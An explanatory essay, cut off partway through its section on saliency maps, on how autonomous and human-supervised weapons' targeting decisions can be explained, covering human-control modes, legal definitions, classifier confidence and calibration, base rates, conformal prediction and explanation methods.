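# What Autonomous and Human-Supervised Weapons Must Explain About Their Decisions

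## Who decides to fire, and who needs an explanation

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can pick out and attack a target that no person chose. The idea predates the current wave of artificial intelligence. Noah Tan notes in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that Israel's Harpy, a drone that by the early 1990s could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters, arguably qualifies. Other weapons use much the same sensors and software, but a person either approves an attack beforehand or can stop one under way. These made up most of the field when *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Salmanowitz, 2018) surveyed it.

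Explanations became an issue with machine learning, in which engineers train software on examples instead of writing out its rules. Such software may label one truck a missile launcher and the next one a truck, and its makers may be unable to explain why. Salmanowitz attributes military officials' reluctance to deploy autonomous weapons largely to this opacity. An explanation here is an account, given to a particular person, of why the system did something or proposes to do it. How a military divides the work between people and machine determines who that person is and what they can still do about the attack.

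### One engagement, step by step

A drone with a camera might be flying over a road where a commander expects enemy tanks. An engagement, meaning a single attack on a single target, starts with detection, in which the software separates an object from the background, perhaps a warm rectangle on the asphalt. The software then identifies the object using a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories. The classifier compares the rectangle with a target profile (the set of sensed features that makes the system treat something as a target) and returns a label such as "tank", usually with a confidence score.

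The next step is selection. There may be four tanks on the road, or one tank next to a bus, and a person or machine has to choose what to attack. The attack follows, and then an assessment of whether the weapon hit what it aimed at, whether that object really was a tank, and who else was nearby.

Software can do most of this work however the military runs the drone. What changes is the place of the person.

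In the recommending mode, the weapon selects a target, but the operator, the person at the controls, must approve the attack. The drone proposes a tank, then keeps circling and does not attack unless the operator approves.

In the supervised mode, the drone goes from selection to attack by itself while the operator watches and can stop it. In practice, inaction now allows the attack instead of preventing it, whether the operator is hesitating or looking at another screen.

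In the autonomous mode, nobody is watching or able to step in. The last human decision is to activate the weapon, before it has detected any tank. By then the commander has decided to use the system and sent it to that road for that hour, with limits on area, duration, types of target and conditions of use. Because the surroundings trigger the weapon, the user does not know at activation which target it will strike, when, or exactly where. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) treat this as the core problem with autonomous weapons.

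In *Who's to Blame (Part 2)*, Scherer (2016) divides the human role into direction (setting the terms of the operation beforehand), monitoring (watching it) and control (changing what the weapon is doing in real time). In the autonomous mode, humans provide only direction. Scherer adds that strong direction can make up for weak monitoring and control, which is why a guided missile that flies unattended to a target somebody has already chosen worries people much less than a drone that searches for its own target.

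### The official definitions

The best-known definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The department defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after someone activates it, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The definition also covers operator-supervised systems, which are designed to let operators intervene and end an engagement, including after a malfunction, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The American term "autonomous" therefore covers weapons both with and without operator supervision, which often causes confusion.

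A semi-autonomous system, by contrast, may attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The system can still find, identify and rank possible targets, time the shot and steer the munition, as long as the operator decides what to attack. This category includes both the recommending mode and an ordinary homing missile whose operator found the target without software.

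A "specific target group" means a particular formation of enemy tanks, for example, rather than a model of tank. Tan, in Just Security, imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may hunt them one by one, so it is also unclear how much the commander's approval covered. A commander may give approval some time before a strike, and it may cover more than the word "approval" suggests.

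The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that these categories depend on the operator's role, not on how advanced the technology is. They may change soon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version yet.

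The main international forum on autonomous weapons is a Group of Governmental Experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted, by consensus, a report whose paragraph 25 characterizes lethal autonomous weapon systems. The paragraph covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari quotes and analyzes it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

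Sari sees two unresolved issues in the wording. First, earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which excluded a weather station that only supplies data to a missile battery. The later phrase, "operating together", is looser, although the group's chair maintained that the meaning had not changed. In a network where one sensor spots a vehicle, a separate program evaluates it and the nearest launcher fires, the "weapon system" may be a different set of parts each time. Anyone who wants an explanation of the attack must first establish which parts were involved. The second issue is the word "capable", which shifts attention from how people use the equipment to what it could do.

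A weapon that can attack autonomously may not be used that way. Anduril, an American manufacturer, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator makes the final call on every attack. The same drone could run in either mode. Salmanowitz also mentions missile defences with both semi-autonomous and fully autonomous settings. The mode therefore depends on how a unit operated a weapon on a given day, which outsiders can struggle to establish. After a 2021 UN report on the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya, some analysts concluded that it had attacked retreating forces autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this.

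"Human-supervised" is a slippery label for the same reason. In the 2012 version of its directive, the Department of Defense applied it to systems that select and attack targets themselves, with a person able to intervene. In looser usage it takes in any weapon with a person somewhere in the process, so that it can mean approving an attack or merely being able to veto one. Those are very different jobs, and the five-level scale in Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, keeps them apart:

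- **L1:** a person selects the target and starts the attack.
- **L2:** a program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
- **L3:** a program selects a target and a person must approve it.
- **L4:** a program selects and attacks, and a supervising person can override it.
- **L5:** a program selects and attacks on the basis of goals set beforehand, with no further human part.

The recommending mode spans L2 and L3. At L2, an operator choosing among four candidates needs to be able to compare them, while at L3, an operator given one candidate to approve most needs to know the grounds for refusing it. Amoroso and Tamburrini would make L1 and L2 the default, allow L3 and L4 as negotiated exceptions, and rule out L5 as incompatible with meaningful human control.

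| | Recommending mode | Supervised mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's part | Approves each attack | Watches and can stop it | Activates the system beforehand |
| If the person does nothing during the engagement | No attack | The attack goes ahead | The attack goes ahead |
| Common slang | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
| US category | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised autonomous | Autonomous |
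| Level on the scale | L2–L3 | L4 | L5 |
| Example | Altius, as its maker describes its use | Phalanx, Iron Dome | Harpy |

### What the law asks of the people involved

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, including the protection of civilians. Three of its rules come up in nearly every argument about these weapons. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the military ones. Proportionality forbids attackers to go ahead when the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. Precaution requires attackers to take all feasible steps to avoid or reduce harm to civilians.

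All of these duties fall on people. Salmanowitz, citing the Pentagon's law of war manual, notes that the law binds persons and not weapons. When a drone reports "tank, 94 per cent", that is only evidence, and a person has to judge whether it is good enough to satisfy the rule of distinction. For autonomous weapons, Boulanin and colleagues say the law requires that the user be able to foresee an attack's effects with reasonable certainty and to limit them.

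### Explainable, predictable, traceable, transparent

Official documents often string these words together, though a weapon can have one of the qualities and lack the others.

Explainability means that someone can obtain the reasons for a particular output. Amoroso and Tamburrini separate it from interpretability, which for them means that operators get enough information they can understand about how the machine is processing its data. Predictability is how reliably people can foresee what the system will do in the conditions of use. A system can be explainable without being predictable. When an old-fashioned landmine detonates, the full explanation is simply that something pressed on the plate, but nobody who lays the mine can foresee who will step on it. A classifier, on the other hand, may perform steadily over thousands of test images while nobody can explain its answer on any one of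 them.

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct the inputs, processing and human choices behind an output. It depends on records, which someone has to decide to keep before anything goes wrong. Transparency means giving people who are entitled to it information about how a system works, what data it uses and what its limits are. A manufacturer can disclose all of this about a program that is still very hard to understand.

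Institutions use terms like "traceable" and "explainable" differently. The Department of Defense's "Traceable" principle is mostly about staff understanding the technology and its documentation. The department also wants technologies and data sources that are "explainable by relevant personnel". The word "by" puts the burden of explaining on trained people and does not require the weapon to produce its own reasons. A draft of the UN report from July 2026 called for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability together, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), though states dispute whether "explainable" belongs in an international text. The group's chair used plainer language when presenting the adopted report to the committee preparing the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*,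 saying that people must be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances.

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what actually caused a system's output. A system can produce a fluent reason that had little to do with its computation.

### Who needs to know, and when

Before activation, testers, legal reviewers and commanders need explanations. Testers need to know which features of a scene cause the system to act and where it makes mistakes. Salmanowitz imagines them running a weapon through simulated environments to see which cues it picked up and how it weighed them. Legal reviewers need to know whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully, and for what. Commanders need to know something narrower, such as what a particular drone will do on a particular road the next morning if there are tractors on it.

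Boulanin and colleagues describe three kinds of control: limits on the weapon's task, targets, area and running time; control of the environment, such as by keeping civilians out; and supervision with the power to intervene. In autonomous mode there is no supervision, so control depends entirely on the other two, and the commander has to set them based on what testers and reviewers learned earlier.

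During an engagement, the explanation is for the operator. The Department of Defense requires a display that trained operators can readily understand, for example one that makes clear which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. An operator approving a recommendation may have minutes to look at the evidence, while one supervising a missile defence may have seconds. Both are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In the autonomous mode, no operator would be there to read an explanation during the engagement, even if the weapon could generate a perfect account of its reasoning in flight.

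After an attack, investigators need enough detail to tell a bad order from a bad sensor reading or a bad test. The people who might answer for an unlawful attack, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini, are the commander, those overseeing the weapon, the manufacturer, engineers, programmers and the officials who reviewed it. Each can deny responsibility by pointing to their limited role and the machine's complexity. The people harmed and their families have a claim to know why the attack happened and whether anyone will answer for it. They are also the worst placed to find out, because they depend on what others recorded and are willing to release.

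An explanation is useful only if the person who receives it can still act on it. Suppose the drone over the road classified a half-hidden vehicle as a tank because of the outline of its front end. An operator who learns this before approving the strike can look again or refuse. A supervisor who learns it two seconds before impact can perhaps abort. A commander who sent the drone out to operate unsupervised reads it the next day, when it can change only the next mission. For this mission, the commander needed to know the evening before how often the system mistakes half-hidden vehicles for tanks. The questions for each mode are therefore what explanation can reach someone in time to change the outcome, and how much it can accurately convey when the evidence behind the decision was uncertain.

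## What a weapon can know about a target, and how to state its uncertainty

When a drone reports "tank, 94 per cent", the figure reflects how much higher the software scored the label "tank" than the other labels on its list. It is not the probability that the commander may lawfully destroy the object.

### How an image becomes a percentage

A camera records a grid of brightness values, and a thermal camera does the same for heat. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which works at night and through cloud, builds an image from radar echoes. The classifier that labels these images is usually a neural network. It passes the pixel values through layers of arithmetic, whose settings engineers have adjusted using labelled examples, and the last layer produces a raw score, or logit, for each category.

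A formula called softmax then converts the logits into positive shares that add up to one:

$$\text{share}_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit for category c, and the sum runs over every category on the list. If the categories are tank, truck and tractor and their logits are 5, 2 and 1, the shares are 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 per cent. The operator's screen rounds the largest share to 94 per cent.

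The shares carry some information, because training penalizes the network when it gives the correct label a small share. But they need not match the true likelihood of each category, as Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025) points out in *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction*. They also have to add up to 100 per cent whatever is on the road. If it is a combine harvester, which has no category here, the network still divides the full 100 per cent among tank, truck and tractor.

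Correctly identifying a target as a tank doesn't settle whether attacking it would be lawful. The crew may have surrendered, or friendly troops may have captured the tank that morning. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) notes that machine targeting requires someone to first turn potential targets into categories. The categories a camera can support are mostly kinds of objects, but the law often depends on who people are and what they are doing.

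### Noise, gaps in training, and facts no sensor supplies

Some uncertainty comes from poor evidence. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) uses thermal images from drones in which the median pedestrian fills a box of 12 by 19 pixels and the smallest about 4 by 12. A box as small as the latter won't show what somebody is carrying. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists speckle (a grainy interference pattern), layover (tall objects appear to lean towards the radar) and jamming among the problems with radar images. A lower pass or a better sensor can reduce this kind of uncertainty.

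The software can still misidentify the object in a sharp image if its training examples included nothing like it. Flying lower for another look may not help, because the gap is in the training data. The operator can't see this gap on the screen, because softmax still assigns probabilities to the classes as usual.

Other facts can't be detected by any sensor on the drone. A perfect photograph of a closed truck doesn't show whether the truck holds ammunition or flour, and a man with a rifle may be a fighter or a farmer guarding sheep. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) describes a combatant who believes someone is a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, is helping them. The person is a civilian, but the belief is unjustified because the charity also treats fighters. Software that relied on the same cue could be right for the same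 bad reason. The paper also describes a drone that normally combines its own classification with an operator's judgment and confirmation from intelligence. If it loses communications, the video alone may not be enough to justify an identification, and the drone may have to withdraw.

A confidence score combines uncertainty from noise and from gaps in training. It leaves out uncertainty about the target's status and intent unless someone has trained the software to guess at them. An explanation that separates these three kinds of uncertainty is more useful, because it helps the operator decide whether to take another look, distrust the classifier or ask someone who knows the area.

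### Why the same flag can be right 71 per cent of the time or 9

In this invented example, a detector catches 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian ones. An army uses it on two roads, each carrying 100,000 vehicles. Military vehicles make up 5 per cent of the traffic on the first road and 0.2 per cent on the second.

| | 5% military | 0.2% military |
|---|---|---|
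| Military vehicles | 5,000 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged (95%) | 4,750 | 190 |
| Civilian vehicles | 95,000 | 99,800 |
| Wrongly flagged (2%) | 1,900 | 1,996 |
| All flags | 6,650 | 2,186 |
| Share of flags that are right | 4,750 / 6,650 = 71% | 190 / 2,186 = 9% |

The hardware, software and error rates are identical. On the second road there are so many civilian vehicles that a 2 per cent error rate produces about ten false flags for every correct one. In general, if b is the share of vehicles that are military, known as the base rate,

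$$P(\text{military}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.95\,b}{0.95\,b+0.02\,(1-b)}$$

A manufacturer can measure the 95 and 2 per cent rates on a test range, at least for conditions like those on the range. It can't measure b there, because b depends on the road and the hour. If half the vehicles in the test were military, 98 per cent of the flags would be right. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise that figure, but it would be almost useless to a commander on the second road.

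An honest report has to state the base rate it assumes and where that number came from. Often the source will be an intelligence officer's estimate, which can go out of date in an afternoon if refugees start using the road.

If the drone looks again and flags the vehicle on the quieter road a second time, the chance that it is military rises from 9 per cent to 82 only if the two looks are independent. They rarely are, because a tractor that resembles a missile launcher from the north will probably still resemble one to the same software a minute later.

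### Calibration

A detector is calibrated when its scores match how often it is right, so that answers with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80 per cent of the time. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives this definition and adds that calibration often breaks down away from the training conditions. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the software's answers into B bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the fraction that turned out right:

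$$ECE=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|acc_b-conf_b\right|$$

N is the number of answers, $n_b$ the number in bin b, $acc_b$ the fraction of those that were right and $conf_b$ their average confidence. For example, 1,000 identifications might be split between two bins. The upper bin has 600, with an average confidence of 95 per cent, and 90 per cent of them are right. The other 400 have an average confidence of 70 per cent, and 60 per cent of them are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, so confidence differs from accuracy by seven percentage points on average.

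A low ECE is worth having but easy to read too much into. Software that returned "5 per cent military" for every vehicle on the busier road would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't help anyone tell military vehicles from civilian ones. ECE also averages within bins, so overconfidence in woodland can cancel out underconfidence in open fields. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that object detectors are generally worse calibrated at the edges of an image than in the middle, which a single overall figure would hide. ECE also leaves out objects the detector missed, because they have no score.

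Somebody also has to decide what counts as a correct detection. Under the usual rule, the software's box and the true box must overlap by at least half, measured as their shared area divided by the total area the two cover. Zhang and Su show that this rule works badly for tiny targets. If the software places a 4-by-12-pixel box two pixels to one side and one pixel too low, the overlap is 0.30 and the rule counts a miss, though the box is plainly on the person. On their test images, a distance-based measure accepted 83.8 per cent of the detections that failed the overlap rule and had no other person competing for the match. When they used a standard training method to improve calibration under the overlap rule, the calibration error rose from 0.065–0.069 to 0.068–0.076, with the values in each range depending on how far people stood out from the background.

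The difficulty is more basic for a person's status, because calibration requires cases whose true answer is known. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) treats ambiguous labels as a distinct source of calibration error in fields such as medical imaging. To calibrate the label "fighter", a military would need a large collection of aerial footage of people verified to be fighters or civilians. If the labels came from analysts watching the same video as the software, the score would at best predict what the analysts would say.

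### When conditions change

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a modern network on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles that has been a standard benchmark for over 25 years. The network scored 99.1 per cent. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, removing the vehicle, and trained the network again. It still scored 73.3 per cent, where guessing would score 10. The ground around the edge was enough to identify most of the vehicles because each type's training and test images shared distinctive background clutter.

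On a newer set, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in several locations, a network scored 96.8 per cent on unseen images from its training locations but only 22.8 per cent on images from new ones. Testing only at the training locations would have missed this drop. Blanking out the background raised the score in new locations to 30.8 per cent, so the surroundings had caused some of the errors.

Accuracy also fell as the viewing angle moved further from those in the training data. With the amount of training data held constant, Shaya measured average accuracy of 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. When only some vehicle types had training images at a given angle, accuracy fell further for the rest. In one test, 30 types had training images at both 15 and 60 degrees, and ten had them only at 15. At 60 degrees, the network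 correctly identified those ten 9 per cent of the time and labelled 89.5 per cent of their images as one of the other 30 types. When no type had training images at 60 degrees, accuracy was 22.4 per cent. The network had apparently learned to associate the 60-degree view with the 30 types.

Shaya describes these errors as confident misidentifications, although the experiment counted labels without examining their confidence scores. A radar system normally records its viewing angle, so it can calculate how far that angle is from the nearest training image of each candidate type and pass the case to an analyst when the gap is large. A statement such as "No training images of this vehicle within 45 degrees" is short and checkable, and it doesn't depend on the network's confidence scores being reliable.

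An enemy will also change the conditions on purpose. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research organization, trained a detector on 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. They measured its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that measures both whether the label is right and how well the box is placed. The score fell from 86.6 to 56.8 on vehicles under foliage, netting and other camouflage. Adding images edited to show camouflage to the training data raised it to 69.9. The photographs were mostly close-ups taken from the ground in which a person could still see the vehicle clearly, so detection from a drone would probably be harder.

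Training a model on the vehicles it must recognise can make it much more accurate in clear conditions, but the benefit may not last in bad weather. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) trained a new final layer for a general-purpose image model on 18 types of military vehicle, which raised its accuracy on clear images from 55.6 to 88.0 per cent. They then covered the images with increasing amounts of simulated snow. Averaged over all levels of snow, the original model kept 54 per cent of its clear-image accuracy and the retrained model kept 36 per cent. Their average accuracies in snow were therefore about 30 and 32 per cent, so the retrained model's advantage fell from 32 points to about 2.

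Software trained on civilian pictures does even worse. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of public detectors on finding only "persons" and "vehicles" in a non-public European military dataset. The best reached an average precision of 29.3 per cent. On small objects seen from the air, none passed 10 per cent under a stricter scoring rule. Some of the shortfall comes from how the boxes are scored, since a box that leaves out a tank's gun barrel loses marks even though the software has found the tank.

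In *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), a study of search-and-rescue drones, three detectors found nobody in daytime images darkened to roughly the level of dim dusk. In 300 real night images, only 2 of 759 people were detected. The operator gets no warning, because the display looks the same whether the detector missed everyone or nobody was there. If a weapon's detector failed this way, a commander weighing the risk to bystanders would see no sign that any were present.

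When accuracy falls, confidence often doesn't fall enough to match, which makes the loss of accuracy more dangerous. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that radar detectors tend to become overconfident when echoes differ from those in training, and *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) found a similar tendency in software that maps satellite images under cloud. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), calibration error on pictures of digits rose from 1.54 in the training domain to 16.2 in a new one. Engineers can recalibrate a model after training by rescaling its scores, but *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that two standard techniques helped little or made matters worse on radar images from MSTAR. In *Query2Uncertainty*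 (2026), recalibrated models for driving ended up close to uncalibrated ones when their inputs were corrupted.

Hekler (2025) found that current image models are often underconfident, rather than overconfident, in familiar conditions, and that recalibrating their confidence scores helps less as conditions drift and can make the scores worse. A commander therefore can't correct the scores with a fixed rule, such as subtracting ten points.

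### Conformal prediction, or returning several labels

If one label with a number is unreliable, the software can return a list instead. Conformal prediction is a way of choosing the list so that it contains the true label at a rate fixed in advance, such as 90 per cent. It works with any classifier. The simplest version that Pourkamali-Anaraki tests goes like this:

1. Engineers set aside labelled images that the classifier never trained on.
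2. For each one, they compute how badly the classifier did, as 1 minus the softmax share of the correct label.
3. They sort these values from smallest to largest. With n images and a permitted error rate α, the cutoff is the value at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 99 images and α = 10 per cent, that is the 90th.
4. For a new image, the list includes every label for which 1 minus its share is no greater than the cutoff.

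Suppose the 90th value is 0.96. The list then includes every label with a share of at least 4 per cent, so the vehicle from earlier, at 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 per cent, is reported as "tank or truck". The cutoff is this low because the correct label had a share of 4 per cent or less in about a tenth of the set-aside images. This classifier has a record of being very sure and wrong, so the operator has good reason to see the second label.

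*Multi-Scale Conformal Prediction* (2025) states the guarantee formally:

$$P(\text{true label is in the list})\ge 1-\alpha$$

This requires the set-aside images and the new one to be exchangeable, which roughly means they come from the same mix of situations and their order carries no information. It doesn't require a good classifier, though a bad one produces longer lists.

Pourkamali-Anaraki tried the method on aerial pictures of fires, floods, traffic collisions and four other kinds of event, with fewer than 400 training images. Over 50 random divisions of the data, the simplest version averaged close to its target of 90 per cent coverage, with fewer than two labels per list. A collision whose lighting resembled a fire got both labels, which is what an analyst would want. In the worst division, coverage was only 83 per cent. Chance could account for much of the shortfall, because each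 test had only 112 images, but a unit in the field would also have to rely on a single division.

The 90 per cent is an average over all images, so it can hide total failure on one category. Suppose there are 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them ambulances. If the lists include the correct category for 900 of the other 980 vehicles and for none of the ambulances, coverage is still 90 per cent. Engineers can compute a separate cutoff for each category, as *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) does, if they have enough examples of each. But this doesn't guarantee coverage for a group they haven't separated out, such as ambulances with mud over their markings.

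The guarantee no longer holds once conditions change. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) showed that coverage held on tissue images like those used for calibration but failed on images from a new domain. It also failed when only the proportions of the categories changed, which is the base-rate problem again. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new domain restored coverage. That might take a hospital some weeks, but a military would need 1,000 correctly labelled images from a battlefield it has not yet entered.

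A circling drone also cannot safely narrow the list by keeping only the labels that appear in every look. According to *Active Sensing and Deferred-Decision Trajectory Optimization for Robust Target Identification* (2026), such a combined list excludes the true target if any earlier look excluded it. By a bound in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026), the error rates of the separate lists can add up. If each list is guaranteed to include the true label 90 per cent of the time, the guarantee falls to 80 per cent after combining two lists and to zero after combining ten.

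### How sure is sure enough

Suppose that somebody does have a trustworthy probability p that a target is lawful. Whether to attack still depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. Attacking goes wrong with probability 1 − p, at the cost of a false attack. Holding fire goes wrong with probability p, at the cost of a missed target. Attacking has the lower expected cost when

$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{false attack}}<p\,C_{\text{missed target}}$$

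Adding p × C_false attack to both sides and dividing gives the threshold:

$$p>\frac{C_{\text{false attack}}}{C_{\text{false attack}}+C_{\text{missed target}}}$$

If a false attack is 19 times as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 19 / (19 + 1), or 95 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99 per cent, and if the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50 per cent.

The ratio of 19 to 1 is a judgment about how much worse it is to kill a family by mistake than to let an enemy vehicle escape, and no test or dataset can supply it. It will differ between a unit hunting supply trucks and one guarding a crowded hospital against a car bomb. People who object to weighing civilian lives against missed tanks still have to decide how much doubt is acceptable, and any answer short of certainty implies a ratio. An engineer who sets a weapon to fire when the probability that the target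 is an enemy exceeds 80 per cent has chosen a ratio of 4 to 1, whether or not anyone discussed it.

The invented detector shows how hard it is to reach 95 per cent. A flag on the busier road, which is right 71 per cent of the time, would justify an attack only if hitting a civilian vehicle were less than 2.5 times as bad as missing a target. On the quieter road, a flag would justify an attack only if missing a target were more than ten times as bad as hitting a civilian vehicle. A flag alone would be right more than 95 per cent of the time only if more than two in every seven vehicles on the road were military.

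The formula also fails if its input isn't the probability that the target is lawful. A softmax share of 0.96 is not that probability, so it does not pass a 95 per cent threshold. *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks*, a paper on software that detects computer intrusions, found that the theoretical threshold performed very badly on uncalibrated scores. Recalibrating the scores and tuning the threshold to the new conditions each improved the results. Operators also often have a third option, which is to wait and gather more evidence. The formula leaves out bystanders near a lawful target and the separate legal rule for cases of doubt about whether someone is a civilian.

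### Numbers, words and ranges

A system or an analyst then has to state the uncertainty in a form that someone else can use. Words are the most natural choice and probably the worst. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) compiles experiments on how people interpret them. In one, "likely" meant 72 per cent on average. In another, the middle half of the answers ran from 55 to 85 per cent. If the threshold for attacking were 80 per cent, one reader of "likely" would attack and another wouldn't.

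According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people also take the same word to mean a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. "Possibly a suicide bomber" would then tend to sound more probable than "possibly a flat tyre", even if the writer meant the same odds by both.

*Words or Numbers?* (2025), reviewing earlier studies, notes that people prefer to state uncertainty in words but to receive it in numbers. They prefer to state it in words partly because a vague forecast is easier to defend after it turns out wrong. This should worry anyone who lets the supplier of a targeting system choose its vocabulary for uncertainty.

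Language models add another source of error if a military uses them to summarize reports. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) gave 11 expressions of probability to 19 models and found that the models rated them as more probable than people do. A model that converts an analyst's "likely" into a percentage could therefore set the percentage too high without anyone noticing.

Numbers avoid these problems but can seem more precise than they are. "94 per cent" looks like a measurement even when it is a softmax share from a scene unlike any in training, and operators may react to the figure without asking what it refers to. A count is harder to misunderstand because whoever gives it has to specify the group. Reading "of 100 vehicles flagged on this road, about 71 are military" prompts an operator to ask how that figure was established.

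The experiments above mostly concern words and single numbers, so the case for ranges here rests on the arithmetic. If intelligence officers can say only that between 0.2 and 5 per cent of the traffic is military, the honest figure for a flag is "9 to 71 per cent". A range that wide is awkward to act on, and a hurried reader may seize on the end that suits them or on the midpoint of 40, which corresponds to nobody's estimate. It helps to say what drives the spread. An invented report for the drone over the road might read:

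> The system flagged this object as a military vehicle, but it could also be a truck. Of 100 such flags, about 71 are right if one in 20 vehicles here is military, and about 9 are right if one in 500 is. The error rates come from daylight tests on open ground. The training data had no images from this angle. The occupants are unknown.

The last item has no percentage because nobody has any data from which to calculate one.

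## How explanations are produced, and whether they are true to the decision

If the drone over the road labels a vehicle as a tank and the operator asks why, the answer could describe how the computation produced the label, for example that the network's score for "tank" rose mainly because of the churned ground around the vehicle. It could instead list evidence that the vehicle is a tank, such as its turret and tracks and a scout's report of tanks there at dawn. Or it could justify attacking the vehicle, on the grounds that an enemy tank is a military objective, no civilians are nearby and the commander's limits allow the attack.

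People call all of these explanations, but any one of them can be right while the others are wrong. An account that attributes the label to churned ground may be correct even though the vehicle is a farm trailer, with no turret and no grounds for attacking it. The turret and tracks listed as evidence may be real even though the software reacted only to the ground, its report that it recognized the turret is false, and the crew has since surrendered. The commander may be free to attack an enemy missile launcher even though the evidence list includes a turret it doesn't have and the account of the computation is false.

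Faithfulness is about whether an explanation correctly states what caused the decision. An operator may care more about the evidence and the justification, but a false causal account hides the conditions under which the system will fail. For example, a network that relies on churned ground to recognize targets may perform well until it encounters a paved road.

### Rules and decision trees

A decision tree reaches a result by working through a series of yes-or-no questions about named facts, such as a vehicle's length, speed and position. The explanation is the series of answers that led to the result. For example, the vehicle was inside the permitted area, longer than six metres and tracked, so the software proposed it for attack. This explanation is always true to the decision because it consists of the same steps the software used to reach it.

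Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose a design along these lines, with a worked example of a rover that inspects drums of radioactive waste. A rule-based program makes the rover's decisions and records the information behind each one. If an operator asks why the rover went to waypoint C instead of B, the program can answer from this record that the sensors indicated an obstacle on the way to B and that a rule forbids collisions. If an inspector asks why the rover can't go to a spot beside a drum, the program tries out the instruction internally and reports which rule blocked it. A weapon with the same design could show a legal reviewer, before anyone activated it, which rule prevents it from attacking outside a given valley.

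Rules usually fail because their inputs are wrong. The label "tracked" comes from a camera and a classifier, and if the classifier mistakes a shadow for tracks, the tree's explanation will accurately describe how it reached a wrong decision. Size is also a problem, because a tree 20 questions deep can have more than a million end points. A reviewer can follow any one route but can't check them all.

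### Heat maps

A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier's answer. Making one requires the image, the trained network and the label to explain. The simplest method computes a gradient for each pixel, which is how much the label's score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. GradCAM uses gradients at one of the network's last layers instead, which gives a coarser map.

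A plain gradient can miss important features when the score has levelled off. With a turret already in full view, brightening one more pixel of it changes little. Integrated Gradients gets around this by starting from a reference image, usually all black, fading it step by step into the real one and adding up the gradients along the way:

$$\text{credit}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

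Here $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel i in the real image, $x'_i$ is its brightness in the reference, f is the score for the label, and t runs from 0 (the reference) to 1 (the real image). The credits for all pixels add up to the difference in score between the two images.

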